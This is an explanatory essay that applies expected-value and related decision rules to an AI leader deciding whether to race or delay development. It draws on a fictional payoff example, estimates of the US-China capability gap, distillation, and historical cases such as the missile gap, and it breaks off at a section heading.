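# Decision rules for an AI leader unsure of its lead: expected value, maximin and minimax regret

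## The leader's choice and a worked example

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. In AI development, one important unknown is how far the most advanced developer is ahead of the next. The leader is that developer, or its country, and the rival is its closest competitor. The leader can race, developing at full speed, or slow, delaying development by a stated number of months and using them for safety work. Its lead is the number of months it can delay before the rival passes it.

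The leader does not know this number. It can measure how many months later the rival's released models match the scores of its own, but either side may be keeping a better model in-house, so this measured gap is only evidence about the lead. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. Some weight the possible leads by their probability, while others are based on the worst case or the loss from guessing wrong, so the leader's choice can depend on which rule it uses.

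### What slowing buys and what it can cost

The case for slowing rests on what researchers could do with the extra months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world and researchers could therefore learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and an extra year or two of alignment work (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, and this is his judgement; nobody has measured the effect. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts figures on the same idea, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if American companies go at full speed and around 40% if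 regulation slows them while they stay ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the numbers only as an example.

The time available for safety work depends on who slows AI development. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, imagines about ten years under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures the time, and two to nine months if a leading company can use only its own lead.

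In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow by more than their lead over China, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, which have not slowed, will pull ahead. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make slowing comfortable, and none had a clear answer.

A leader that delays for longer than its lead is overtaken. It loses the prize and may also suffer a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible disaster from unsafe AI, which would harm both leader and rival, whichever of them caused it. The chance of a catastrophe then depends on the rival's precautions, and the rival may have taken none. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes racing as a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage, which fits a rival that is catching up at least as well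 as it fits a leader.

### Options, states and payoffs

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the standard formulation of such a problem. The decision-maker chooses from a fixed set of options. The states are the ways the world may be, which the decision-maker does not control. A payoff is the value of an option in a state. The states must be mutually exclusive and, as the textbook treatment in *Decision Theory* adds, exhaustive, so that exactly one is true.

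The first step in choosing is to discard dominated options. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski report something close to consensus on this step, if finding the dominated options takes no resources. There is no such consensus on how to choose among the remaining options, because each does better than the others in some states and the decision-maker cannot see which state holds.

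How much the decision-maker knows about the states also matters. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A fire insurer faces risk, since it can count how many houses burn in a year. Someone facing Knight's uncertainty has nothing to count, usually because the situation is too nearly unique to belong to any group of similar cases. The length of an AI leader's lead is probably uncertain in this sense, since there are no records of earlier races from which to estimate how often the lead turned out to be, say, five months.

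Luce and Raiffa (2012), in *Individual decision making under uncertainty*, a chapter first published in 1957, sort decisions into those under certainty, under risk and under uncertainty. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the probability of each result. Under uncertainty, in their strict sense, the probabilities are completely unknown or not even meaningful. Many real choices fall in between. For example, a leader may be confident that its lead is longer than a week and shorter than five years, but have no idea how to divide the probability within that range. So people now commonly use "uncertainty" loosely for everything short of known probabilities, and "deep uncertainty" for the harder case in which one can list the possible states but has no well-supported probabilities for them. Dominitz and Manski treat "ambiguity" and "Knightian uncertainty" as synonyms for deep uncertainty.

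Knight thought the distinction often made little practical difference, because a person with a single decision to make turns an opinion into something like odds and acts on them as on any other odds. He also doubted that a sensible person looks at any one case in complete isolation from others, except where a whole fortune or a life is at stake. A choice that may end in catastrophe falls under that exception.

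### The example

The example below is fictional. Its numbers come from no study or forecast, and they serve only to keep the arithmetic short.

A leader can race, delay by 4 months, or delay by 8 months. Its lead is 2, 5 or 9 months, but it does not know which. If it races and finishes first, the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Each 4 months of safety work halves that chance, to 20% after the shorter delay and 10% after the longer one. A safe win by the leader is worth 100, a safe win by the rival 60, and a catastrophe 0. A rival that overtakes the leader does so by racing, with the same 40% chance of catastrophe.

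For a delay of *d* months and a lead of *L* months, this gives two cases:

- if *d* is no greater than *L*, the payoff is 100 × (1 − 0.4 × ½^(*d*/4));
- if *d* is greater than *L*, the payoff is 60 × (1 − 0.4) = 36.

| Option | Lead of 2 months | Lead of 5 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Delay 4 months | 36 | 80 | 80 |
| Delay 8 months | 36 | 36 | 90 |

If the leader has a 5-month lead and delays for 4 months, it resumes with a month to spare and still gets there first, now with a 20% chance of catastrophe. The payoff is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. If it delays for 8 months with the same lead, the rival passes it in the sixth month. The rival's system then decides the outcome, so the leader's safety work doesn't affect the result, and the payoff is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 0 = 36.

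Each payoff is therefore already an average over two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. The example treats catastrophe as a risk in Knight's sense, with a known probability, and treats only the lead as deeply uncertain.

No option dominates another, because each is best at one of the three possible leads. If the lead is 2 months, racing yields 60 and either delay yields 36. If it is 5 months, the 4-month delay is best at 80, followed by racing at 60 and then the 8-month delay. If it is 9 months, the 8-month delay is best. A leader that knew its lead would therefore have no difficulty choosing.

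The list of states therefore matters more than it seems to. If the leader persuades itself that a 2-month lead is impossible, racing is dominated, because it yields 60 in both remaining states while the 4-month delay yields 80 in both. If the leader rules out a 9-month lead instead, the 8-month delay is dominated, because the 4-month delay ties with it at 2 months and beats it at 5. Dominitz and Manski warn that a decision-maker whose list of states is unrealistically small will discard options that should have stayed. They are equally wary of a list so long that it includes states that credible information would rule out.

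The leads of 2, 5 and 9 months each represent a range, because the payoffs depend only on whether the lead is too short for the 4-month delay, long enough for that delay but too short for the 8-month one, or long enough for both. A true lead of 3 months would give the same payoffs as 2, and 14 the same as 9. A leader with more delays to choose from would need to consider more ranges.

The sizes of the payoffs also deserve some suspicion. *Against racing to AGI* uses its own payoff table and cautions readers to put little weight on the numbers beyond their order. That is reasonable for a table about dominance, which depends only on the order. But some of the rules for choosing among undominated options add, multiply or subtract payoffs, so the difference between 36 and 50 can change the advice.

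### The value of a rival's win

The 60 is a judgement about how bad it would be for the rival to win safely, and leaders disagree about it. A 2016 model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), represents this judgement with a parameter called enmity, a number *e* between 0 and 1. If a team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, it values a competitor's safe win at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 1 a team considers a competitor's safe win as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins safely. The 60 corresponds to an enmity of 0.4.

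Public arguments span much of that range. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for slowing down but insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which suggests a figure for a Chinese win well under 60. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports President Trump's shorter version, "whoever wins AI wins", which he offered as a reason not to slow down at all. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination, and someone who shares his doubts would choose a higher number.

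The choice depends heavily on how much the leader values a rival's win. If that value is 0, a leader that is overtaken gets 0, so either delay is a gamble, while racing scores 60 in every column. If it is 100, being overtaken is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, the same as racing. The 4-month delay then scores 60, 80 and 80, and dominates racing. So a leader that did not care who won would have no reason to race, whatever it believed about its lead, as long as it thought the rival no more reckless than itself. At any value below 100, racing is no longer dominated.

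### Three simplifying assumptions

The example assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on what the leader does, so the lead is fixed before the leader chooses. Luce and Raiffa distinguish problems of this kind from games, in which the uncertainty comes from the decisions of other players pursuing their own ends. Treating the rival as a player could change the problem considerably. *Against racing to AGI* describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's better choice whatever the other does, and then disputes it. The lead may also depend on the leader's choice even if the rival does not respond strategically. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers get a good part of their progress from American models, so an American slowdown would slow them too.

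The leader in the example also knows that racing carries a 40% chance of catastrophe and that 4 months of work will halve it. Real leaders know neither, and the first number matters a lot. If the chance is 10% for both leader and rival, racing is worth 90, a successful 4-month delay 95, and being overtaken 54, so by delaying the leader risks losing 36 points to gain 5. If the chance is 80%, the three values are 20, 60 and 12, so the leader risks losing 8 points to gain 40. People who agree about the lead can still disagree about slowing down because they assume different chances of catastrophe.

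Finally, the leader chooses its delay only once. After picking the 8-month delay, it waits all 8 months, even if it learns in the third month that the rival is only weeks behind.

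## What is known about the size of a lead

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown limited by the size of the lead. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm that they have, not that development should halt.

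The limit applies as long as there is no global agreement, so Amodei wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" in the meantime. He already held a version of this view in February 2025. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reported then that he proposed using export controls to stay two years ahead of China and spending part of that time on safeguards.

The people Qian asked in Washington said that tighter export controls would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with slowing. They could not say how large a lead would be enough, and the policies they favoured implied only that a larger lead is always better. Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical. Americans who worry about China point to its engineers, its data and its electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States. But Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds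 of that electricity, and China's AI companies are short of advanced chips, which extra power cannot replace. If Qian is right, a better measurement of the lead would not settle the matter.

In the worked example, a lead is enough if it is at least as long as the delay the leader wants, which answers Qian's question. But people want very different delays. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than most estimates of the lead. Lifland (2026), speaking for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He says the American lead is much shorter than that and concludes that the world probably needs an international agreement.

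### The estimates

Most estimates come from comparing models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's hacking tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, based its estimate on computing power instead, and ChinaTalk reports the result.

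| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models, general index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, same index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Chinese open-weight models and US closed models, hacking tasks | Models released up to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
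| IFP, as ChinaTalk reports it | US and Chinese computing power | 2026 | 13 months, or 6.5 after distillation |

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available, finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, and counts the time between the two dates. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The 14-month gap comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024. The gap grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, then shrinks, so it varies a good deal around its average. In December 2025 no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months.

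Comparing open and closed models is a fair substitute for comparing countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best American models of four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

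The same institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so China seems to have been catching up on hacking tasks, but AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It also notes that two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps it has recorded, and that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

IFP calculated that the top American companies' advantage over the Chinese ones in computing power, about 16 to one, should alone produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past. It then estimated that Chinese companies recover about half of that lead by distillation, meaning training on the outputs of American models. The remaining 6.5 months are close to Epoch AI's estimate of seven, which is somewhat reassuring because the two methods are so different.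 But ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation scarce, and the conversion from computing power to months is imprecise. For example, if 16 times the computing power gives a 13-month lead and every doubling counts equally, ten times gives a lead of about 11 months, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years.

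### Why the measured gap is not the lead

The measured size of a lead can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. In mid-2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 wrote that the benchmark results, taken at face value, suggested that China had caught up, but rejected that reading. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on 41 security flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that the model was far behind the leading American models on that test. SPAR (2026), a research project covering 447 models, found that the measured gap varies almost fivefold with the metric.

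Even on a single index, the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, a score of 145.3, with a range from 139.8 to 153.2. At the bottom of that range, the model would have been more than seven months behind the leading American models, and at the top it would have been ahead of all of them. Averaging over many models reduces this error, but a leader deciding what to do next month cares most about the rival's latest model.

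Measuring the lead by release dates adds a further error. If the leader keeps each model in-house for *a* months before release, the rival keeps its own for *b* months, and the measured gap between releases is *g*, then the gap between completion dates is *g* + *a* − *b*. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, and it roughly guesses that this adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month estimate.

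In the example, those two months decide whether the longer delay, of 8 months, succeeds. A leader with a 7-month lead is overtaken and gets 36, while a leader with a 9-month lead gets 90. The payoffs are fictional, but a real leader would also have to base its choice on a guess about how long companies hold back their models.

A secret project would make *b* impossible to estimate, because a developer that releases nothing has no measured gap. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* observes that neither the two governments nor their companies have any incentive to disclose progress or difficulties. Outsiders therefore rarely see the true state of the competition until some development reveals it, and secrecy can hide a rival's weakness as easily as its strength.

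Even a perfect measurement of the gap might not give the size of the lead. The gap is the time since the leader had the capabilities the rival has now, whereas the lead depends on how fast the rival will improve from here. The two are equal only if the rival improves as fast as the leader did, which depends partly on what it gets from the leader.

### Drafting

ChinaTalk borrows the word "drafting" from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind and can keep up with less effort. In AI, roughly, the leader spends heavily on experiments, many of which fail, until it finds a method that works and releases a better model. The follower can then train its own model on that model's answers. It also knows that the method works, so it can skip the failures. A few months later, it can buy much the same training data at a fraction of the price. It learns some of the rest from researchers'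 blog posts, gossip and theft. By the time the follower has caught up with that model, the leader has released another.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is the best documented way that followers benefit from a leader's work. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. One of them, MiniMax, accounted for about 13 million of those and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined. Benefiting from leaders' work helps explain how companies that spend so much less on computing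 power stay only months behind.

A follower that learns from the leader's models by distillation may slow down when the leader does. On IFP's figures, if the American companies stopped improving their models today, the Chinese companies would need about 13 months to reach the same level without distillation, and about 6.5 months if distillation kept helping as much as it does now. But distillation would help less and less as they drew closer, because a model gains little from one that is only slightly better, and it would stop helping once they were level. The Chinese companies would therefore pass the American ones between 6.5 and 13 months after the halt, which makes the lead longer than the measured gap. This calculation assumes that Chinese computing power keeps growing as before.

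Less drastic slowdowns could work in a similar way. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance might hardly change. Delaying only the release would give companies more time for testing but would not slow the growth of capabilities. A limit on the computing power that American companies may use would slow them directly, though perhaps by less than one might expect. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, halving that advantage would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

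These arguments weaken Amodei's limit, which, like the worked example, assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. It is unclear how much they weaken it, because the follower can keep distilling models that are already public. According to ChinaTalk, China has also gained most from following the leader, and come closest to it, in agentic coding, the skill most useful for building the next model. A rival that became good enough at AI research to manage alone would no longer depend on the leader's pace.

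American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic reports early evidence that hiding its models' full reasoning, together with other defences, has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences keep working, the lead should grow, but a slowdown by the leader would do less to slow the rival.

Theft could remove the lead altogether. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a finished model or the methods behind it overnight, and notes that the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state. He considers the American lead in computing power more dependable, and thinks the United States has about nine times as much as China. He estimates that the leading American company could do research about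 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart with equally good models, and so regain some of the lost time.

### Two misjudged races

Governments have misjudged leads before. The essay *Are you really in a race?* describes two cases, relying mainly on books by the historian Richard Rhodes and the defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg. Ellsberg took part in the second case and later devised the urn experiment behind the theory of ambiguity aversion.

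In 1939 many physicists feared that Germany would be first to build an atomic bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and those physicists saw no reason they would lose their lead. Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an American programme, and he approved one in October 1941. In June 1942 Germany decided against a comparable effort. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed elsewhere.

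An Allied intelligence mission found proof in captured German papers in late 1944 that Germany had dropped out of the race for a bomb. By Ellsberg's account, fear of a German bomb still drove the scientists until Germany surrendered in May 1945. Three months later the United States used two bombs against Japan. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the mistaken race may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, but this is speculation. The fear was reasonable when Roosevelt acted on it, because Germany had not yet decided against building a bomb, but it was a mistake to keep racing after Germany had stopped.

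The missile gap was a plainer mistake. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the Gaither Report warned the American government that the Soviets were pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Air Force and the CIA expected them to have several hundred by 1961 at the latest, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. A 1961 intelligence estimate showed that no such force existed. Ellsberg puts the Soviet total at four missiles, against about forty American ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had claimed to be turning out missiles "like sausages", and American analysts had believed him.

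By then the United States had already sped up its own missile programme. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, let the Soviets know in a speech that Washington knew they had been bluffing. *Are you really in a race?* argues that Khrushchev took this as a deliberate humiliation, and that it may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later.

The two cases show that intelligent people with access to secret information can be wrong about a rival for years, including about who is ahead. They cannot show how often this happens, because the essay was a search for races that rested on mistakes. It includes one error in the other direction, in which American officials expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, four years after the war, with a great deal of help from spies in the American programme.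 This drafting on American work made the American lead much shorter than it had seemed. Unlike with missiles, anyone can test a rival's released AI models, so a leader has evidence that Ellsberg and his colleagues lacked. None of this gives a leader a well-supported probability that its lead is 2 months rather than 9.

### Leads between companies in one country

The leads between American companies are probably shorter and even harder to measure. In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9. The companies released these models within about three weeks of each other, and the error ranges overlap, so it is unclear from the scores who was ahead. Since January 2026, a difference of 8 points has corresponded to roughly four months, so the 4-point gap between first and third would correspond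 to about two months.

Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic have since pulled ahead of the other American companies. That would lengthen their leads over Google but not over each other. Ideas also travel quickly between companies that hire from the same pool of researchers. A company that slowed alone would therefore have little time before a rival caught up, which is a reason for Amodei's proposal that companies in democratic countries slow down together. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

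## Expected value: weighing the leads by probability

A leader that is willing to put a probability on each possible lead can calculate an option's expected value by multiplying the option's payoff at each lead by the probability of that lead, then adding up the results. Under the expected-value rule, it chooses the option with the highest expected value. The probabilities are its prior, which may rest on a hunch or on counted cases. Dominitz and Manski describe this approach, which they call Bayesian decision theory, as perhaps the most widely discussed way to choose among undominated options.

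If the leader in the example thinks all three leads equally likely, the 4-month delay has the highest expected value, at (36 + 80 + 80) / 3 = 65.3, compared with 60 for racing and 54 for the 8-month delay. Other priors can lead to other choices.

| Probability of leads of 2, 5 and 9 months | Race | Delay 4 months | Delay 8 months | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 60 | 65.3 | 54 | Delay 4 months |
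| 50%, 30%, 20% | 60 | 58 | 46.8 | Race |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 60 | 75.6 | 79.2 | Delay 8 months |

None of these priors is absurd, given how widely the estimates of the American lead vary, and each makes a different option best.

### How sure the leader must be

A leader comparing one delay with racing does not need a whole prior. It needs only *p*, the probability that its lead is at least as long as the delay. With probability *p* it gets the payoff of a successful delay, and otherwise the payoff of being overtaken. The delay therefore beats racing when

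*p* > (racing − overtaken) / (delay − overtaken).

For the 4-month delay this is (60 − 36) / (80 − 36) = 24/44, or about 55%. For the 8-month delay it is 24/54, or about 44%. The longer delay needs a lower probability because it gains more when it succeeds, but a lead of at least 8 months is also less likely than a lead of at least 4. If the leader knows its lead is at least 4 months, it should prefer the longer delay only if it is more than about 81% sure that the lead is at least 8 months, because choosing the longer delay over the shorter one gains 10 points if the lead is that long and loses 44 if it is not.

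The threshold for the 4-month delay rises if the leader values a rival's win less. When it values a safe win by the rival at 0, it must be 75% sure that its lead is long enough.

The chance of catastrophe matters at least as much. Call this chance *r* if the leader races. A 4-month delay that ends in time halves it, which adds 50*r* to the payoff. A delay that ends too late hands the win to the rival, which costs 40(1 − *r*). If *q* is the probability of being overtaken, the delay is better as long as

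*q* < 50*r* / (50*r* + 40(1 − *r*)).

| Chance of catastrophe from racing | Gain if the delay ends in time | Loss if overtaken | Highest acceptable chance of being overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 36 | 12% |
| 20% | 10 | 32 | 24% |
| 40% | 20 | 24 | 45% |
| 60% | 30 | 16 | 65% |
| 80% | 40 | 8 | 83% |

Published estimates of this chance cover most of the table. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of limits on AI development, uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 75% for development at full speed. It also cites a group of forecasters who put an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. These estimates are not strictly comparable because they cover different periods and different kinds of disaster. With these estimates, the formula favors delay when the chance of being overtaken is below 79%, 29% and 6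 to 12%, respectively. A leader that believed the first estimate would delay for 4 months even if it expected to be overtaken, while one that believed the surveys would need to be roughly 90% sure of its lead to do the same.

### What learning the lead is worth

Expected value also measures how much the leader would gain by learning its true lead before choosing. It would race if the lead were 2 months, delay 4 months if it were 5, and delay 8 months if it were 9. With equal weights on the three leads, its expected payoff would be (60 + 80 + 90) / 3 = 76.7, which is 11.3 points more than the 65.3 it can expect without knowing. Decision theorists call this difference the value of perfect information. It is large for this example, where a successful 4-month delay gains only 20 points over racing. The value is 12 points under the 50/30/20% prior and 6.8 under the 10/10/80% prior, where the leader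 is already fairly confident that its lead is 9 months.

Real intelligence is narrower and less reliable. At equal weights, learning for certain whether the lead is at least 4 months is worth 8 points, and learning whether it is at least 8 months is worth 4.7. An intelligence report on whether the lead is shorter than 4 months is worth 3.7 points if such reports are right 80% of the time, and nothing if they are right only 60% of the time. At 60%, a leader told that its lead is short would still think the lead 57% likely to be at least 4 months. That is above the 55% threshold, so the leader would delay for 4 months whatever it was told.

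A leader should therefore put the most effort into getting information that could change its choice. More tests of the rival's released models may not provide it. Dominitz and Manski study problems in which data are missing for a reason, such as surveys that some people refuse to answer, and point out that a larger sample with the same gaps does not help. The rival's unreleased models are similarly missing from the public record. Learning about them takes a different kind of evidence, such as findings from espionage or inspections.

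Inspections are one way for each side to verify what the other is doing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about level, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest data centres were idle. Such inspections could help a leader whose choice depends on whether its rival is two or nine months behind, though they would not reveal a hidden project.

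In the example, information cannot lower the leader's expected value, because the leader can always ignore it. But information may lower it if the rival reacts to what the leader learns. Information is worthless to a leader that will not act on it, as in the last months of the American race for the atomic bomb.

### The case for the rule

A leader facing a single race can't defend averaging with a long-run argument, as an insurer can. Over thousands of policies, an insurer that follows the rule will almost certainly do better than one that doesn't.

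The statistician Leonard Savage gave a different defence in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He began with a person's preferences between options, without assuming any probabilities. He then set out axioms, or conditions that he thought a reasonable person's preferences should meet. One is that the person can compare any two options and their preferences do not run in a circle. Another is that someone who would rather bet on one event than another keeps that preference when the prize changes. Together with a few more technical conditions, these imply that the person chooses as if they had one set of probabilities for the states and one scale of value for the results, and always picked the option with the highest expected value.

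The most important axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two options give the same result in some state, that state should not affect the choice between them. In the example, both delays yield 36 at a lead of 2 months. If being overtaken at that lead were worth 0 or 59 instead, the leader would have no reason to change which delay it prefers. The principle seems hard to deny, although Ellsberg designed his urn experiment to show that thoughtful people sometimes violate it.

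Savage's result weakens the objection that nobody can estimate probabilities by counting past AI races, because its probabilities describe how a consistent person chooses and don't require such records. The result also answers part of Knight's worry about choices that put everything at stake, because the scale of value already includes the person's attitude to risk. Someone who dreads catastrophe can give it a far lower value than the financial loss alone would suggest. Economists call the values on this scale utilities and usually call the rule expected utility.

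But the axioms require only consistency, so a leader certain that its lead is 2 months and a leader certain that its lead is 9 months can both satisfy them.

### Where the probabilities come from

Equal weights seem the natural choice for a leader that knows nothing about its lead. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes named this approach the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to think one more likely. Keynes also saw the problem that the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

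If the three possible leads are equally likely, there is a two-thirds chance that the lead is long enough for the 4-month delay. But the leader could just as well list two states, a lead shorter than 4 months and a lead of 4 months or more. Each state then has a probability of one half, which is below the 55% threshold, so the leader races even though it has learned nothing new.

Spreading the probability evenly over a range of months does not solve the problem, because the leader has to choose where the range ends, and the best option depends on that choice. Racing is best if the range runs from 0 to 6 months, and the 4-month delay is best if it runs from 0 to 12 months. If the leader knows only that its lead is longer than a week and shorter than five years, an even spread puts 87% of the probability on leads of 8 months or more, and the 8-month delay is best.

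The difficulty also arises in serious models. In one version of his model, Bostrom gives equal weight to seven levels of risk from advanced AI (1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99%), which average 50%. Without the top three, they would average 19%. He uses the equal weights to study the value of safety tests, which doesn't require the average to be right, but readers should not take the 50% as an estimate of the danger.

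A related problem arises when the leader adds a state it had overlooked, such as a secret rival project. Dominitz and Manski observe that the states already on the list must then lose some probability, because the total must stay at one. The leader has to decide how much without having learned anything new about those states.

Bayesians can reasonably reply that few of them would use the principle of indifference here. The leader knows something about its lead from measured gaps, the companies' release habits and the effects of drafting. A prior that combines this evidence is better than an even spread. The leader can also revise that prior as more evidence comes in, and people who start with different priors usually move closer to agreement as they see more of the same evidence.

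The leader may have to choose before there is enough evidence on the lead for that to happen. Manski calls precise conclusions that rest on assumptions without credible support "incredible certitude." He and Dominitz apply the phrase to researchers who must choose a prior with little basis for the choice. A leader that puts the chance of a long enough lead at 52% races and one that puts it at 58% delays for 4 months, but no evidence described so far could distinguish between those two figures.

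Bayesians can answer that the leader has to do something. If it races, it acts as if the chance were below 55%, whether or not it writes a number down, and an explicit number at least lets others challenge it. That's true, but it doesn't make the number more trustworthy. The exact figure matters only if the threshold lies inside the range of probabilities that the evidence leaves open. If the whole range is above 55%, the leader can delay for 4 months without settling on a figure. If the range runs from 40 to 70%, the choice depends on the prior, and a leader might prefer to keep a set of priors and choose in a way that takes all of them into account.

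### Small chances of extreme outcomes

An expected value can also depend almost entirely on a very unlikely outcome. Suppose the leader fears a one-in-a-thousand chance that being overtaken would lead to permanent tyranny, which it values at −100,000. The expected value of being overtaken then falls from 36 to about −64, and the leader must be 86% sure of its lead before it delays for 4 months. Suppose instead that the leader thinks any AI system built by racing, whoever builds it, has the same small chance of causing something equally bad, and that 4 months of safety work would rule this out. The threshold then falls to 17%. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-thousand chance in a race that has never happened, yet a guess at one could decide for or against the delay.

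The usual reply is that there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, so a very small probability can have only a very small effect on expected value. In the example, payoffs run from 0 to 100, so changing any probability by one in a thousand moves an expected value by at most a tenth of a point.

Jones (2023) shows in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much such a limit can matter. The model has a single planner who decides whether to use an AI that raises economic growth but may kill everyone. In one version, the planner's utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and utility has no upper limit. If the AI would make consumption infinite at once, this planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. In other versions, utility has an upper limit, as in many standard economic models.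 Even infinite consumption then justifies an extinction risk of only about 7%, or 2.6% if the planner is more averse to risk.

The contrast is similar when growth is merely very fast. In a simpler version of the model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Jones says these risk figures are made up. The planner with unlimited utility runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. The planner with limited utility stops after four and a half years, with a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% a year, neither planner uses the AI.

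A limit on value therefore removes the extreme results, but the level of the limit is a further judgement, and people can disagree about it as much as about the prior. A limit on the value of consumption may not be enough. When Jones assumes that AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk with fast growth rises from 4.9% to 29% for a planner with limited utility, because longer lives can be weighed directly against the risk of dying.

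### Waiting against danger

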